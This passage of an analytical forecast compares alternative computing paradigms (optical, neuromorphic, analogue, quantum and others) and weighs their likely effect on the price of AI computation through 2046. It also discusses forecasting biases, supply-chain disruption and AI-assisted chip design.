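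Even with 4-bit numbers, the sums need more precision than the inputs. Adding 128 products of two 4-bit numbers can give a 15-bit result, and a converter with fewer bits loses the lowest bits. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before conversion to preserve them, at the risk of cutting off the largest values.

### What the 2025 machines could do

Three papers in *Nature* in 2025 described optical computers much more capable than earlier ones. Two came from the start-ups Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for Lightelligence, compare the two in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. The third, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), came mostly from Microsoft.

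| Machine | Grid | Tasks | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's Envise | Four of 128 × 128 | Image recognition, language processing, Atari games | 16-bit format with shared scale factors | 65.5 trillion operations a second |
| Lightelligence's PACE | 64 × 64 | Optimisation problems | 7.6 bits on average | 3 nanoseconds per cycle |
| Microsoft's analog optical computer | 16 × 16 | Small images, curve fitting, optimisation problems | 9 bits | About 20 nanoseconds per cycle |

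Lightmatter's processor does best on accuracy and software. It ran standard networks, including the language model BERT, from PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual programming tools. On one image-recognition test, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. If the digital version got 95% of the images right, the optical one would get about 93%.

PACE was built for optimisation problems, which it solves by repeatedly feeding its output back in until the answer stops changing. It accepts only ones and zeros as input. Liu and colleagues report that it is about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs, while Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, gives a factor of 500. The higher figure may come from a misunderstanding, because Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* describes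 a 500-fold cut in delay compared with small circuits or single photonic components, not GPUs.

Either way, the result is about delay, not operations per second. At 1 gigahertz, a 64 × 64 grid does at most 8 trillion operations a second, under 1% of the H100's 16-bit speed. Electronics also account for most of the delay. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* gives 0.15 nanoseconds for the optical step in an earlier version with the same size of grid. If the step takes as long in the newer version, it fills about 5% of the 3-nanosecond cycle.

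Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analogue. Light does the multiplication and analogue circuits do the other operations. The signal loops through both until it stops changing, and then the machine reads out a digital result. This works for neural networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, but most large language models use many different layers.

The test on small images also shows that the optics may do only a small part of a job. Digital electronics first reduce 784 pixels to 16 numbers, which takes 12,544 multiplications, and later turn 16 numbers into ten scores, which takes another 160. The optical loop does 256 multiplications about nine times, for a total of 2,304. That is 15% of the multiplications, so even if the optics cost nothing, the arithmetic would cost only about 15% less. The share should be larger in bigger networks, but Kalinin and colleagues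 built only the small one.

### Energy and silicon compared with a GPU

Lightmatter's processor does about 0.82 trillion operations a second per watt, including the power for its lasers. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits and a B200 about 2.3 trillion. The number formats are not identical, but the comparison favours Lightmatter because the GPUs' power includes their memory stacks, while Lightmatter's package contains only photonic cores and control chips. It would also take 15 of Lightmatter's processors to match the throughput of one H100, so Dumé's report that the new chips match electronic ones in raw performance is hard to accept for AI work.

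Those 15 processors would take up some 21,000 mm² of silicon, or 30% of the area of a standard wafer, because each has four photonic dies of about 350 mm². One H100 takes up a sixty-third of a wafer. Each Lightmatter package also contains 50 billion transistors to control a million photonic components. Photonic chips don't need the newest process nodes, and both start-ups used standard manufacturing methods, so their wafers should be cheaper than TSMC's most advanced ones. But optical parts can't shrink the way transistors did. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of where the field may go, points out that their size depends on the wavelength of light, which is around a micrometre.

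Larger grids could change the energy comparison. Lightmatter's team thinks one die could hold a 512 × 512 grid, with 16 times as many elements. At the same clock speed, four such dies would do about 1,050 trillion operations a second, slightly more than an H100. If conversions use most of the power, total power would rise only fourfold, and the processor would do about 3.3 trillion operations a second per watt, 1.5 times as many as the B200 of 2024. GPU efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, a GPU released about a year and a half after the B200 would match the optical processor.

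Microsoft's projected lead is much larger. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a full-scale machine would do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per watt, compared with 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs. This machine would hold 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the grid they built, and use each weight about 40 times as often. It would need 25 optical modules, each about 4 cm across, and Kalinin and colleagues call the necessary miniaturisation a challenge. The 111-fold lead is a design target, so a forecaster should trust it less than a measurement.

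### Prototypes and products in 2026

University prototypes from 2026 are still small. *LightIN*, a programmable photonic system, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with about 6 bits of precision. It uses 1.875 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, about four times Kalinin and colleagues' figure for GPUs. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) has nine inputs and three outputs. It fits in a standard server rack and works with PyTorch, so software may be less of an obstacle than the small number of inputs and outputs.

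Two companies are closer to selling optical processors for AI. One of them, the German firm Q.ANT, ran a large language model in November on a photonic processor and an AMD GPU working together. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* that commercial systems should follow in the second half of 2027. The demonstration shows that light can do part of the computation, but the part left to the GPU limits the overall gain.

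Ceres, formerly called Opticore, announced a 256 × 256 photonic processor on 8 December, along with $65 million in funding. The company claims the processor is up to 100 times as energy efficient as electronic processors. Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m* reports that the company also says its chips suit standard manufacturing. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't name an electronic system for comparison or give measurements for a complete system. The 100-fold figure may therefore apply only to the optical multiplication.

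None of these energy figures can replace a price. Lightmatter's priorities are also discouraging, since it says it is "fully committed" to connecting chips with light rather than calculating with it.

### How much to add to the forecast

Experts differ widely on timing. GESDA expects photonic processors to become a popular way to run AI models within five years and to replace conventional hardware in several important tasks within 25. McMahon expects the first advantage to come where the input is already light, as in a camera, because the machine doesn't have to convert it first. McMahon's view fits the 2025 results better. But success in cameras would barely affect the price of training or running large language models.

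A 5% chance that optical computing lowers the industry's average price by 2036 seems reasonable to me, and a 20% chance by 2046, though an estimate drawn from the base rate alone would be misleadingly precise. The 2036 figure is below the 11% to 27% base rate because that range covers every possible successor to the transistor, and because optical computing still does badly on whole-system cost.

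Suppose Microsoft's 111-fold lead in energy efficiency proves real and its optical computer launches in 2035. If GPUs keep getting more efficient at their past rate, that lead will shrink to 8.5-fold by then. By the earlier calculations, cutting all of a data centre's power-related costs by that factor, with hardware costs unchanged, would make computation 1.3 times cheaper. The high case for 2046 assumes a tenfold reduction in half of all costs, which would also require cheaper hardware.

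| Case | Gain by end of 2036 | Gain by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | None |
| Central | None | None |
| High | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

The high case also assumes that most buyers switch. The best reason to raise these odds would be an independent test in which a complete optical server ran a standard large language model for less money per token than the newest GPUs can.

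## Applying the same tests to neuromorphic and quantum computing

Neuromorphic and quantum computing will probably not lower the average price of AI computation by 2036 either. Neuromorphic chips already run small language models on little power, but running large ones takes a lot of silicon or reduces accuracy. Quantum computers suit a few specialized problems, but they would be billions of times slower than a GPU at ordinary arithmetic.

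### How neuromorphic chips save energy

In a spiking chip, the most brain-like kind of neuromorphic hardware, each artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a short pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The chip does arithmetic only when a spike arrives, so inactive neurons use little energy. If one neuron in ten is active and designers have removed nine in ten connections, the chip does 1% of the multiplications in the full network.

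Fetching weights from memory uses a lot of energy, which in-memory computing avoids by doing arithmetic in the memory that holds them. The analogue version stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. A voltage on the cell produces a current equal to voltage × conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. With 0.2 and 0.5 volts on cells of 3 and 2 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6 microamps.

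Analogue chips have the same conversion problem as optical ones, because each column's current has to be converted back into a digital number. Memory cells with the same setting also conduct slightly differently, and in some materials their conductance drifts over time. For these reasons, *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* puts fully analogue designs at technology readiness level 4 to 5 out of 9, which means laboratory prototypes.

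Networks for spiking chips are difficult to train. The usual method adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which requires outputs that change smoothly, but a spike either happens or doesn't. Developers get around this by using a smooth approximation of the spike. Muir and Sheik argue in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, that training deep spiking networks this way is now routine.

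*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*, describes more obstacles. Models written for one neuromorphic chip are hard to move to another, and the field lacks both tools for deploying large models and agreed benchmarks. Nvidia's CUDA software, by contrast, works with a huge range of existing programs, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls CUDA's maturity the decisive advantage of GPUs.

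The neuromorphic market is still tiny. The research firm Yole, which *In-Sensor-Memory Computing* cites, put sales of neuromorphic sensors and processors at $28 million in 2024 and expects them to reach $8.3 billion by 2034. Even the 2034 figure is 7% of what Nvidia took in during one quarter of 2026.

### NorthPole and Hala Point

IBM's NorthPole is the most convincing brain-inspired chip for language models, although Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it out of their history of the field because its basic units are not neurons. The chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and never fetches weights from outside the chip. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model with 3 billion parameters running on 16 NorthPole cards with the same model running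 on several Nvidia GPUs. The H100 and L4 results below are for a single card.

| Hardware | Users at once | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 1,381 | 46 | 19 |
| NorthPole | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 | 42 |

IBM's headline figure is that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100 serving one user. The advantage falls to 8.8-fold when the H100 serves 16 users and to 2.2-fold against the L4. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for nearly everything, while the GPUs did their arithmetic in 16 bits. The figures include only the power drawn by the cards. In a larger NorthPole system, each card and its share of the servers drew 119 watts, almost three times the 42 watts per card in this comparison.

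NorthPole could still be a cheap way to run small models. If an H100 costs $26,000 and serves 16 users, a NorthPole card would match its throughput per dollar at a price of about $13,800. The card should cost much less than that to make, because it needs no high-bandwidth memory and uses an old 12 nm process.

Large models are hard to run on NorthPole because each chip holds only 224 million bytes. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, used 84 cards for a model with 8 billion parameters. By their count, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 440. Its 120 billion weights, at 4.5 bits each, take up about 68 billion bytes, which fit in the memory of one H100. The 440 cards would generate text much faster than the H100, but an operator has to buy all of them before serving the first user. At the same ratio of cards to parameters,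 *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, with 550 billion parameters, would need about 2,000 cards in seven racks.

Long conversations make this worse. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the text the 8-billion-parameter model could consider from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the number of simultaneous users fell from 28 to 14. If that pattern holds, a single user with about 57,000 tokens would fill the memory of all 84 cards.

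NorthPole remains a research prototype with no announced sales date. The project's founder, Modha (2026), reports in the blog post *False Positives and False Negatives* that this line of chips has received over $225 million in US government funding since 2008. The post also reports a move to a new start-up in August 2026.

Intel's Hala Point is closer to a brain in design, with 1.15 billion spiking neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel (2024) says it can do up to 20 quadrillion operations a second, and more than 15 trillion a second per watt with 8-bit numbers, over five times the H100's efficiency. But the test network had only a tenth of its possible connections, only a tenth of its neurons were active, and its input was random noise, so it performed no useful task.

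Intel also gives a rate of 380 trillion synapses a second. If each synapse counts as a multiplication and an addition, that is 0.76 quadrillion operations a second, so the figure of 20 quadrillion probably includes operations that the chips skipped. In a dense network they could skip almost nothing, and the whole machine might be slower than a single H100, which does about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second.

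NorthPole and Loihi 2 are both digital chips that compute with transistors, so a forecaster who counts a gain from them here should not count it again under chip design.

### Language models on spiking chips

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's chip. Its weights have only three possible values, which lets the chip replace multiplications with additions. They ran one block of the network on a Loihi 2 chip and estimated the performance of the whole model from preliminary tests. These are the results for one user and 8,000 tokens:

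| Hardware and model | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 400 million | 15.2 | 812 | 2,258 | 7.6 |
| H100, 370 million | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |

Loihi 2 does well against the Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's module for robots and other small devices. The H100's writing speed is not a fair comparison, because the software here must have left the chip mostly idle. In IBM's tests, an H100 wrote about 30 times as fast for one user with a model eight times as large. Reading gives the H100 enough work, and there it is eight times as fast as Loihi 2 and uses less than half the energy.

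Serving one user at a time also favours neuromorphic chips more generally. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) compares Loihi 2 with the Jetson on speech recognition and reports that processing many samples together cut the GPU's energy per sample up to 20-fold. Data centres usually have many requests they can process this way, but a phone or robot often has only one.

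The 370-million-parameter model also performed worse, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, while a conventional model with 500 million parameters averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that difference to training, which a better-funded developer could fix.

Spiking models also run poorly on the hardware most developers own. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking model with 194 million parameters generated 22.8 tokens a second on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming GPU. A similarly sized version of GPT-2 generated 91.5 on the same card and used about a third of the energy per token. A neuromorphic chip could do better, but only two of the spiking model's main operations take spikes as input, and the paper gives no energy estimate for such a chip.

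Training on neuromorphic chips is at an earlier stage. *A highly energy-efficient multi-core neuromorphic architecture for training deep spiking neural networks* presents a design that would do 1.05 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt in a 28 nm process. An H100 does 1.4 trillion per watt but uses a far newer process, so the design itself looks efficient. Its developers have demonstrated it on reprogrammable chips, with spiking networks instead of large language models.

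The largest speedups are for tasks other than running language models. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, describes a Peking University chip that beat an A100 at modelling brain structures. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) reports speeds more than 1,000 times those of GPUs and TPUs, but for a model of an analogue processor, not a physical one. Neither figure is much use for estimating the price of running a language model.

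### Analogue memory large enough for big models

Until recently, analogue in-memory chips could hold only small networks. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at IBM and the memory maker Micron, describes a device that largely removes this limit. It consists of a logic chip bonded to 3D flash, the memory in solid-state drives, which stacks its cells in many layers. The device holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 in a 2023 chip that used another kind of memory. At the new density, all the weights of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would fit on roughly 1.6 wafers, instead of the more than 110 needed at the 2023 chip's density.

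Accuracy is less certain. The results were about as noisy as those from a digital chip with weights of between 3 and 4 bits. On an image test with ten categories, the network scored 95.96%, compared with 96.39% in software. With 100 categories, it scored 76.57%, compared with 79.8%. The larger loss on the harder test is a bad sign for language models, which choose among many thousands of possible tokens. Developers are working on the problem. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) is about running models accurately without retraining them, and *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) is about noise in the model's stored record of the conversation.

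The device has no clear lead in energy efficiency over a B200. It does up to 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt with 8-bit inputs, while a B200 does about 4.6 trillion at 8 bits. It also does about a quarter as much arithmetic per square millimetre as an H100, partly because each array calculates with one layer of cells at a time. Narayanan and colleagues expect a leaner logic chip to improve this considerably.

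The saving depends on the task. According to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), analogue arithmetic helps most when a language model processes a prompt, because arithmetic is then the bottleneck. When the model generates text, moving weights and other data can cancel much of the saving. A chip that holds all the weights avoids most of that traffic, so the extra capacity matters. AI agents also process long inputs, which increases the share of work that could benefit.

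Such a chip would mainly run models that are already trained. Training changes the weights at every step, and flash is slow to rewrite and wears out. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, set the weights cell by cell with high-voltage pulses. The record of a conversation also changes with every token, so the chip would still need ordinary memory to store it.

### Why quantum computers would not make FLOP cheaper

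A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum algorithm manipulates these combinations so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and the right one becomes likely when someone reads the result. For certain problems, this takes far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. But each step is slow, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, considers quantum steps unlikely to become faster than ordinary ones. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer steps.

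Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, worked out how large that advantage must be. They imagined a quantum computer that might exist within a few decades, with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that each complete an operation in 10 microseconds. Error correction spreads the information in one such "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and repair errors. Their calculation for 16-bit numbers goes as follows:

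1. One multiplication takes 200 operations in sequence, or 2 milliseconds.
2. The circuits for it occupy about 474 logical qubits, so the machine has room for 21 multipliers.
3. Together these do 21 ÷ 0.002 = 10,500 multiplications a second.

A single Nvidia A100 chip does 195 trillion operations a second, about 19 billion times as many as the quantum computer. If the quantum computer rented for $2.26 an hour, the average rent of an H100 over the past year, a dollar would buy about 17 million FLOP instead of 6 × 10^17.

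Getting data into a quantum computer is just as hard. Hoefler and colleagues estimate an input rate of 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 for the GPU. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses 31 billion bytes of weights for each token, and loading them at 1 gigabit a second would take over four minutes. Some quantum algorithms for linear algebra are exponentially faster in theory, but they lose this advantage if the computer first has to read in a large matrix.

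Quantum computers can therefore compete only on problems with little data and a large saving in steps. Suppose a quantum algorithm has to evaluate some function X times. With a quadratic speed-up an ordinary computer needs X² evaluations, with a cubic one X³, and so on. The quantum computer breaks even when

X^(k−1) = 19 billion

where k is 2 for a quadratic speed-up, 3 for a cubic one and 4 for a quartic one. The last two columns give the running time at which it catches up with one GPU.

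| Speed-up | X at break-even | One multiplication per evaluation | 1,000 multiplications per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 19 billion | 20 days | 56 years |
| Cubic | 136,000 | 13 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| Quartic | 2,600 | 0.25 seconds | 4 minutes |

Hoefler and colleagues used a specialised chip almost three times as fast as the GPU and reached the same conclusion, that a practical advantage requires at least a cubic or quartic speed-up. Many proposals for training neural networks on quantum computers offer only a quadratic speed-up. The most promising uses are in chemistry and materials science, where the speed-up can be exponential.

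### Replies and roadmaps

The argument against quadratic speed-ups depends heavily on the quantum computer's speed, because the break-even time falls with the square of that speed. A machine 100 times as fast would cut the 56 years in the table to two days against a single GPU, but break-even against 1,000 GPUs working in parallel would still take more than five years. Hoefler and colleagues also consider functions that a GPU can't evaluate in parallel, which would slow the GPU about 100,000-fold, but they call that case extremely unrealistic.

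Other researchers think focusing on solving familiar problems faster is too narrow. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) discusses finding a state that a quantum system would settle into as it cools. A quantum computer can do this efficiently, while an ordinary one provably can't if a widely held conjecture is true. That is a good reason to build quantum computers, but it doesn't affect the price of multiplying matrices.

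Quantum hardware is improving. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) cites experiments that gave accurate results for circuits too large for an ordinary computer to simulate by brute force. But better classical methods have sometimes caught up. The workshop report describes a quantum simulation of magnetism that brute force could not match. Other researchers then reproduced its results on ordinary computers by exploiting the structure of the problem.

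In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM plans a machine in 2029 that can run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, and one in 2033 that can run a billion operations on 2,000. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) puts the first practical uses, such as certified random numbers and some physics simulations, at between a million and a billion operations. It puts broad use in chemistry, materials science and optimisation at between a billion and a trillion.

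If IBM keeps to its schedule, the 2033 machine would barely reach the broad range, with a fifth of the qubits that Hoefler and colleagues assumed. A trillion operations is still very little by AI standards, since an H100 does that many 16-bit FLOP in about a millisecond.

### Superconducting, reversible and thermodynamic computing

Superconducting computers switch tiny currents that flow without resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each switch uses very little energy, but removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes several hundred watts or more of electricity. Even so, researchers at Yokohama National University estimated in 2020 that their 4-bit superconducting processor, MANA, used about an eightieth of the energy of a comparable semiconductor chip, including cooling. MANA had about 20,000 switches, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. *BrainFreeze* proposes combining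 this technology with neuromorphic designs, but nobody has shown that superconducting circuits can store a large neural network or supply it with data.

Reversible computing recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Charging a wire gradually wastes less energy than charging it at once, and a reversible circuit can then return part of the charge to the power supply. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a silicon test chip had recovered some of its energy this way. But the loss shrinks only as the switching slows down. If reversible chips cost the same as today's but ran at half the speed, a data centre would need twice as many to do the same work. In Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt model, computation would then cost 1.4 times as much as now, even if electricity, cooling and buildings were free.

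Thermodynamic computing uses the natural noise in very low-power circuits to draw random samples, which some AI models need in large numbers. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) introduced language-model-like networks for the company's Z1 chip and claimed over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. The chip is made of silicon transistors, so it should be easier to manufacture than most alternatives. But each random element connects to only 16 others, which forces the networks to be sparse, and conventional processors still do part of the work. Extropic presents the work as a study of how the chip could help, so the 100-fold figure needs confirmation from a complete system.

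### How the candidates compare

The next table applies the six tests to every candidate, including optical computing. Each gain is how much the price would fall for the work a technology can do, assuming the technology succeeds. Most gains are 1.3-fold, the earlier result for a tenfold cut in power-related costs alone. Appuswamy and colleagues quote the World Economic Forum as attributing about 80% of AI's environmental footprint to running models and 20% to training, so a technology that can't train models could do at most about 80% of the work. The other shares and the dates are rough judgements.

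| Candidate | Possible gain | Share of AI work | Earliest volume supply | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 1.3-fold | Up to 80%, running models | About 2030 | Whole-system cost |
| Spiking chips | 1.3-fold | Under 10%, mostly sensors and small devices | After 2030 for data centres | Suitable operations |
| Digital chips with all memory on board, such as NorthPole | Up to 2-fold for small models | 10% to 20% | About 2029 | Whole-system cost for large models |
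| Analogue in-memory | 1.3-fold, or 2.5-fold if hardware also costs half as much | About 50%, running models with fixed weights | Mid-2030s | Accuracy |
| Quantum | None for ordinary FLOP | Close to zero | After 2033 | Suitable operations |
| Superconducting | 1.3-fold | Most, in principle | After 2040 | Manufacture in volume |
| Reversible | 1.3-fold at most, and a loss if chips run much slower | Most, in principle | After 2035 | Whole-system cost |
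| Thermodynamic | 1.3-fold | Under 20%, mostly sampling | About 2030 | Suitable operations |

Analogue in-memory computing could bring the largest gain because it might reduce both power use and the need for expensive high-bandwidth memory. If it made half of all AI work 2.5 times cheaper, the industry's average price would fall by a factor of 1.4. Making 80% of the work 1.3 times cheaper would lower it by a factor of only 1.2.

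A forecaster should not multiply the gains in the table, because most of the candidates would cut the same power bill and many would compete for the same work. If two succeed, the total gain will be closer to the larger of their gains than to the product. The high case for optical computing, a 1.3-fold gain by 2036 and 1.8-fold by 2046, is therefore large enough for all the new paradigms together in 2036. A cheap and accurate analogue memory chip could justify a little more than 1.8-fold by 2046, but only if it also suits most of the work of running large models.

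## Making room for unknown unknowns

The last of Heim's four sources is whatever the other three leave out. In a price forecast it works as a multiplier with a central value of 1, because nobody can say whether surprises will make computation cheaper or more expensive on balance. It therefore widens the forecast's range without shifting its center. For the end of 2036, past technology forecasts suggest a 90% range from a sixfold loss to a sixfold gain.

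People who estimate from a list of causes, including experts, tend to leave too little room for causes that aren't on the list. That is a reason to keep this range wide, even though it looks too wide next to the ranges for transistors or profit margins.

### The car that wouldn't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

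Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if nothing got lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
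| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share into "other". The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. The rest went to the branches still on the diagram. For example, when the diagram left out the starting and ignition systems, students raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

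The groups were small, but a second study by the same researchers found the same effect. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject are less biased but still don't adjust fully. The cause of the bias is less clear. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important ones. All three could affect a forecaster who works from a list of hardware improvements.

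The percentages don't carry over to a price forecast, because shares of car failures have to add up to 100 while the factors in the forecast multiply. People in the experiments also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches, so a forecaster who lists eight new computing paradigms separately may expect more from them than one who lists them under a single heading.

### Surprises that raise the price

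A list of sources of progress leaves out most of the events that could slow or reverse that progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as countries that play a large role in chipmaking. TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print their finest patterns. War, an earthquake or a trade dispute in any of these countries could make computation more expensive for years.

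Suppose a blockade of Taiwan stops progress from 2034 through 2036. At the baseline rate of 35% a year, price-performance ends up a factor of 2.5 below where it would have been. If buyers also have only half the computing capacity they expected, and their total spending stays the same, each unit costs twice as much. Together, these effects reduce price-performance fivefold, so the baseline's 20-fold gain becomes a 4-fold one. These inputs are invented, but a loss of that size doesn't require extreme assumptions.

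Losing factories would cause similar damage even without a war. A new factory takes years to build, and it can't produce advanced chips until its lithography machines are built and installed. Export controls, by contrast, raise the price only for some buyers, such as Chinese customers limited to Nvidia's H20. They may lower prices elsewhere for a while if they leave more of the best chips for other customers.

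A disaster can also affect several sources of progress at once. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Similarly, a blockade of Taiwan would delay new transistors and chip designs, and raise profit margins for companies that still had chips to sell. A forecaster who treats the low cases for these sources as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of them happening together.

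Forecasters can overcorrect, however. Participants in studies by Slovic and colleagues overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. A forecaster may likewise give too much weight to a war over Taiwan and too little to a gradual loss of interest in funding semiconductor research.

### Can AI design better chips?

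Heim's 2021 examples of hardware progress don't include AI that designs chips. Some AI design tools already existed, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, lists Google's AlphaChip from the same year. But these tools helped with single steps, and agents that take a design from the first idea to a finished layout are much newer.

At the end of 2025, language models still needed a lot of help to design processors. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), they designed two simple ones with guidance from engineers, especially during debugging and the step that turns code into circuits. Three months later, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an agent that worked alone. It started from a 219-word specification and produced the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, testing it against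 a reference simulator along the way.

That processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Without its cache memory, it covers 0.003 mm², roughly 1/300,000 of the area of an H100. The agent used a 7 nm design kit made for research, so no factory could have produced the chip as designed. The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), is more relevant to AI prices because it describes an agent that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. It also reports that the first system reasoned poorly about chip architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Some people in the industry had objected that the underlying models might have seen similar open-source processors in training.

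By October, AI agents were also designing analogue circuits. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), one agent reads research papers and turns each into a hypothesis to test, while others simulate the candidate circuits, check them and draw the layout. This is closer to research than to drafting, although a small filter is far simpler than a GPU.

Cheaper design work barely lowers the price of a popular chip, because development makes up less than 1% of that price. It makes a much bigger difference for specialised chips made in small runs. If a design costs $1.2 billion and the maker sells only 100,000 chips, cutting that cost by 90% saves $10,800 per chip. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of developing a new leading-edge chip at well over $400 million and say that checking it for errors often takes more than half of total spending, so an agent has to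 be good at finding mistakes as well as drawing circuits.

### How much faster could hardware improve?

The larger possible effect is on the pace of research. If AI improves chips, developers can run more and better AI, which can improve chips again. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure the strength of this loop by how many times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative research doubles. If it doubles more than once, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes less time than the last.

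Davidson and colleagues estimate that the recent past saw about five doublings for each doubling of research effort. The figures from Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law give a similar 4.5, since transistor counts doubled almost 19 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times. Davidson and colleagues then assume that human thinking makes up 60% of research inputs, with equipment and materials making up the rest, so doubling thinking alone gives three doublings. They double this figure because better hardware also makes the AI researchers smarter. They then lower it to about four because easy ideas run out, and lower it again for physical limits. They are very roughly 65% confident that the loop would accelerate.

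The central estimates for the next ten years imply a weaker loop. Transistors and repeatable design gains together add 20% a year. If research effort keeps growing at 7% a year, as it did in Bloom's data, each doubling of cumulative research yields 2.7 doublings of FLOP per dollar, or 1.6 for thinking alone. Both figures are still above one, but they leave less room for error.

Cumulative research that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years without help from AI. The next table shows what extra thinking by AI would add.

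| Average research thinking, 2027–2036 | Cumulative total by 2036 | Extra gain at 1.6 doublings | Extra gain at 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 1.25 times as much | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Twice as much | 1.5 times as much | 1.9-fold | 3.4-fold |
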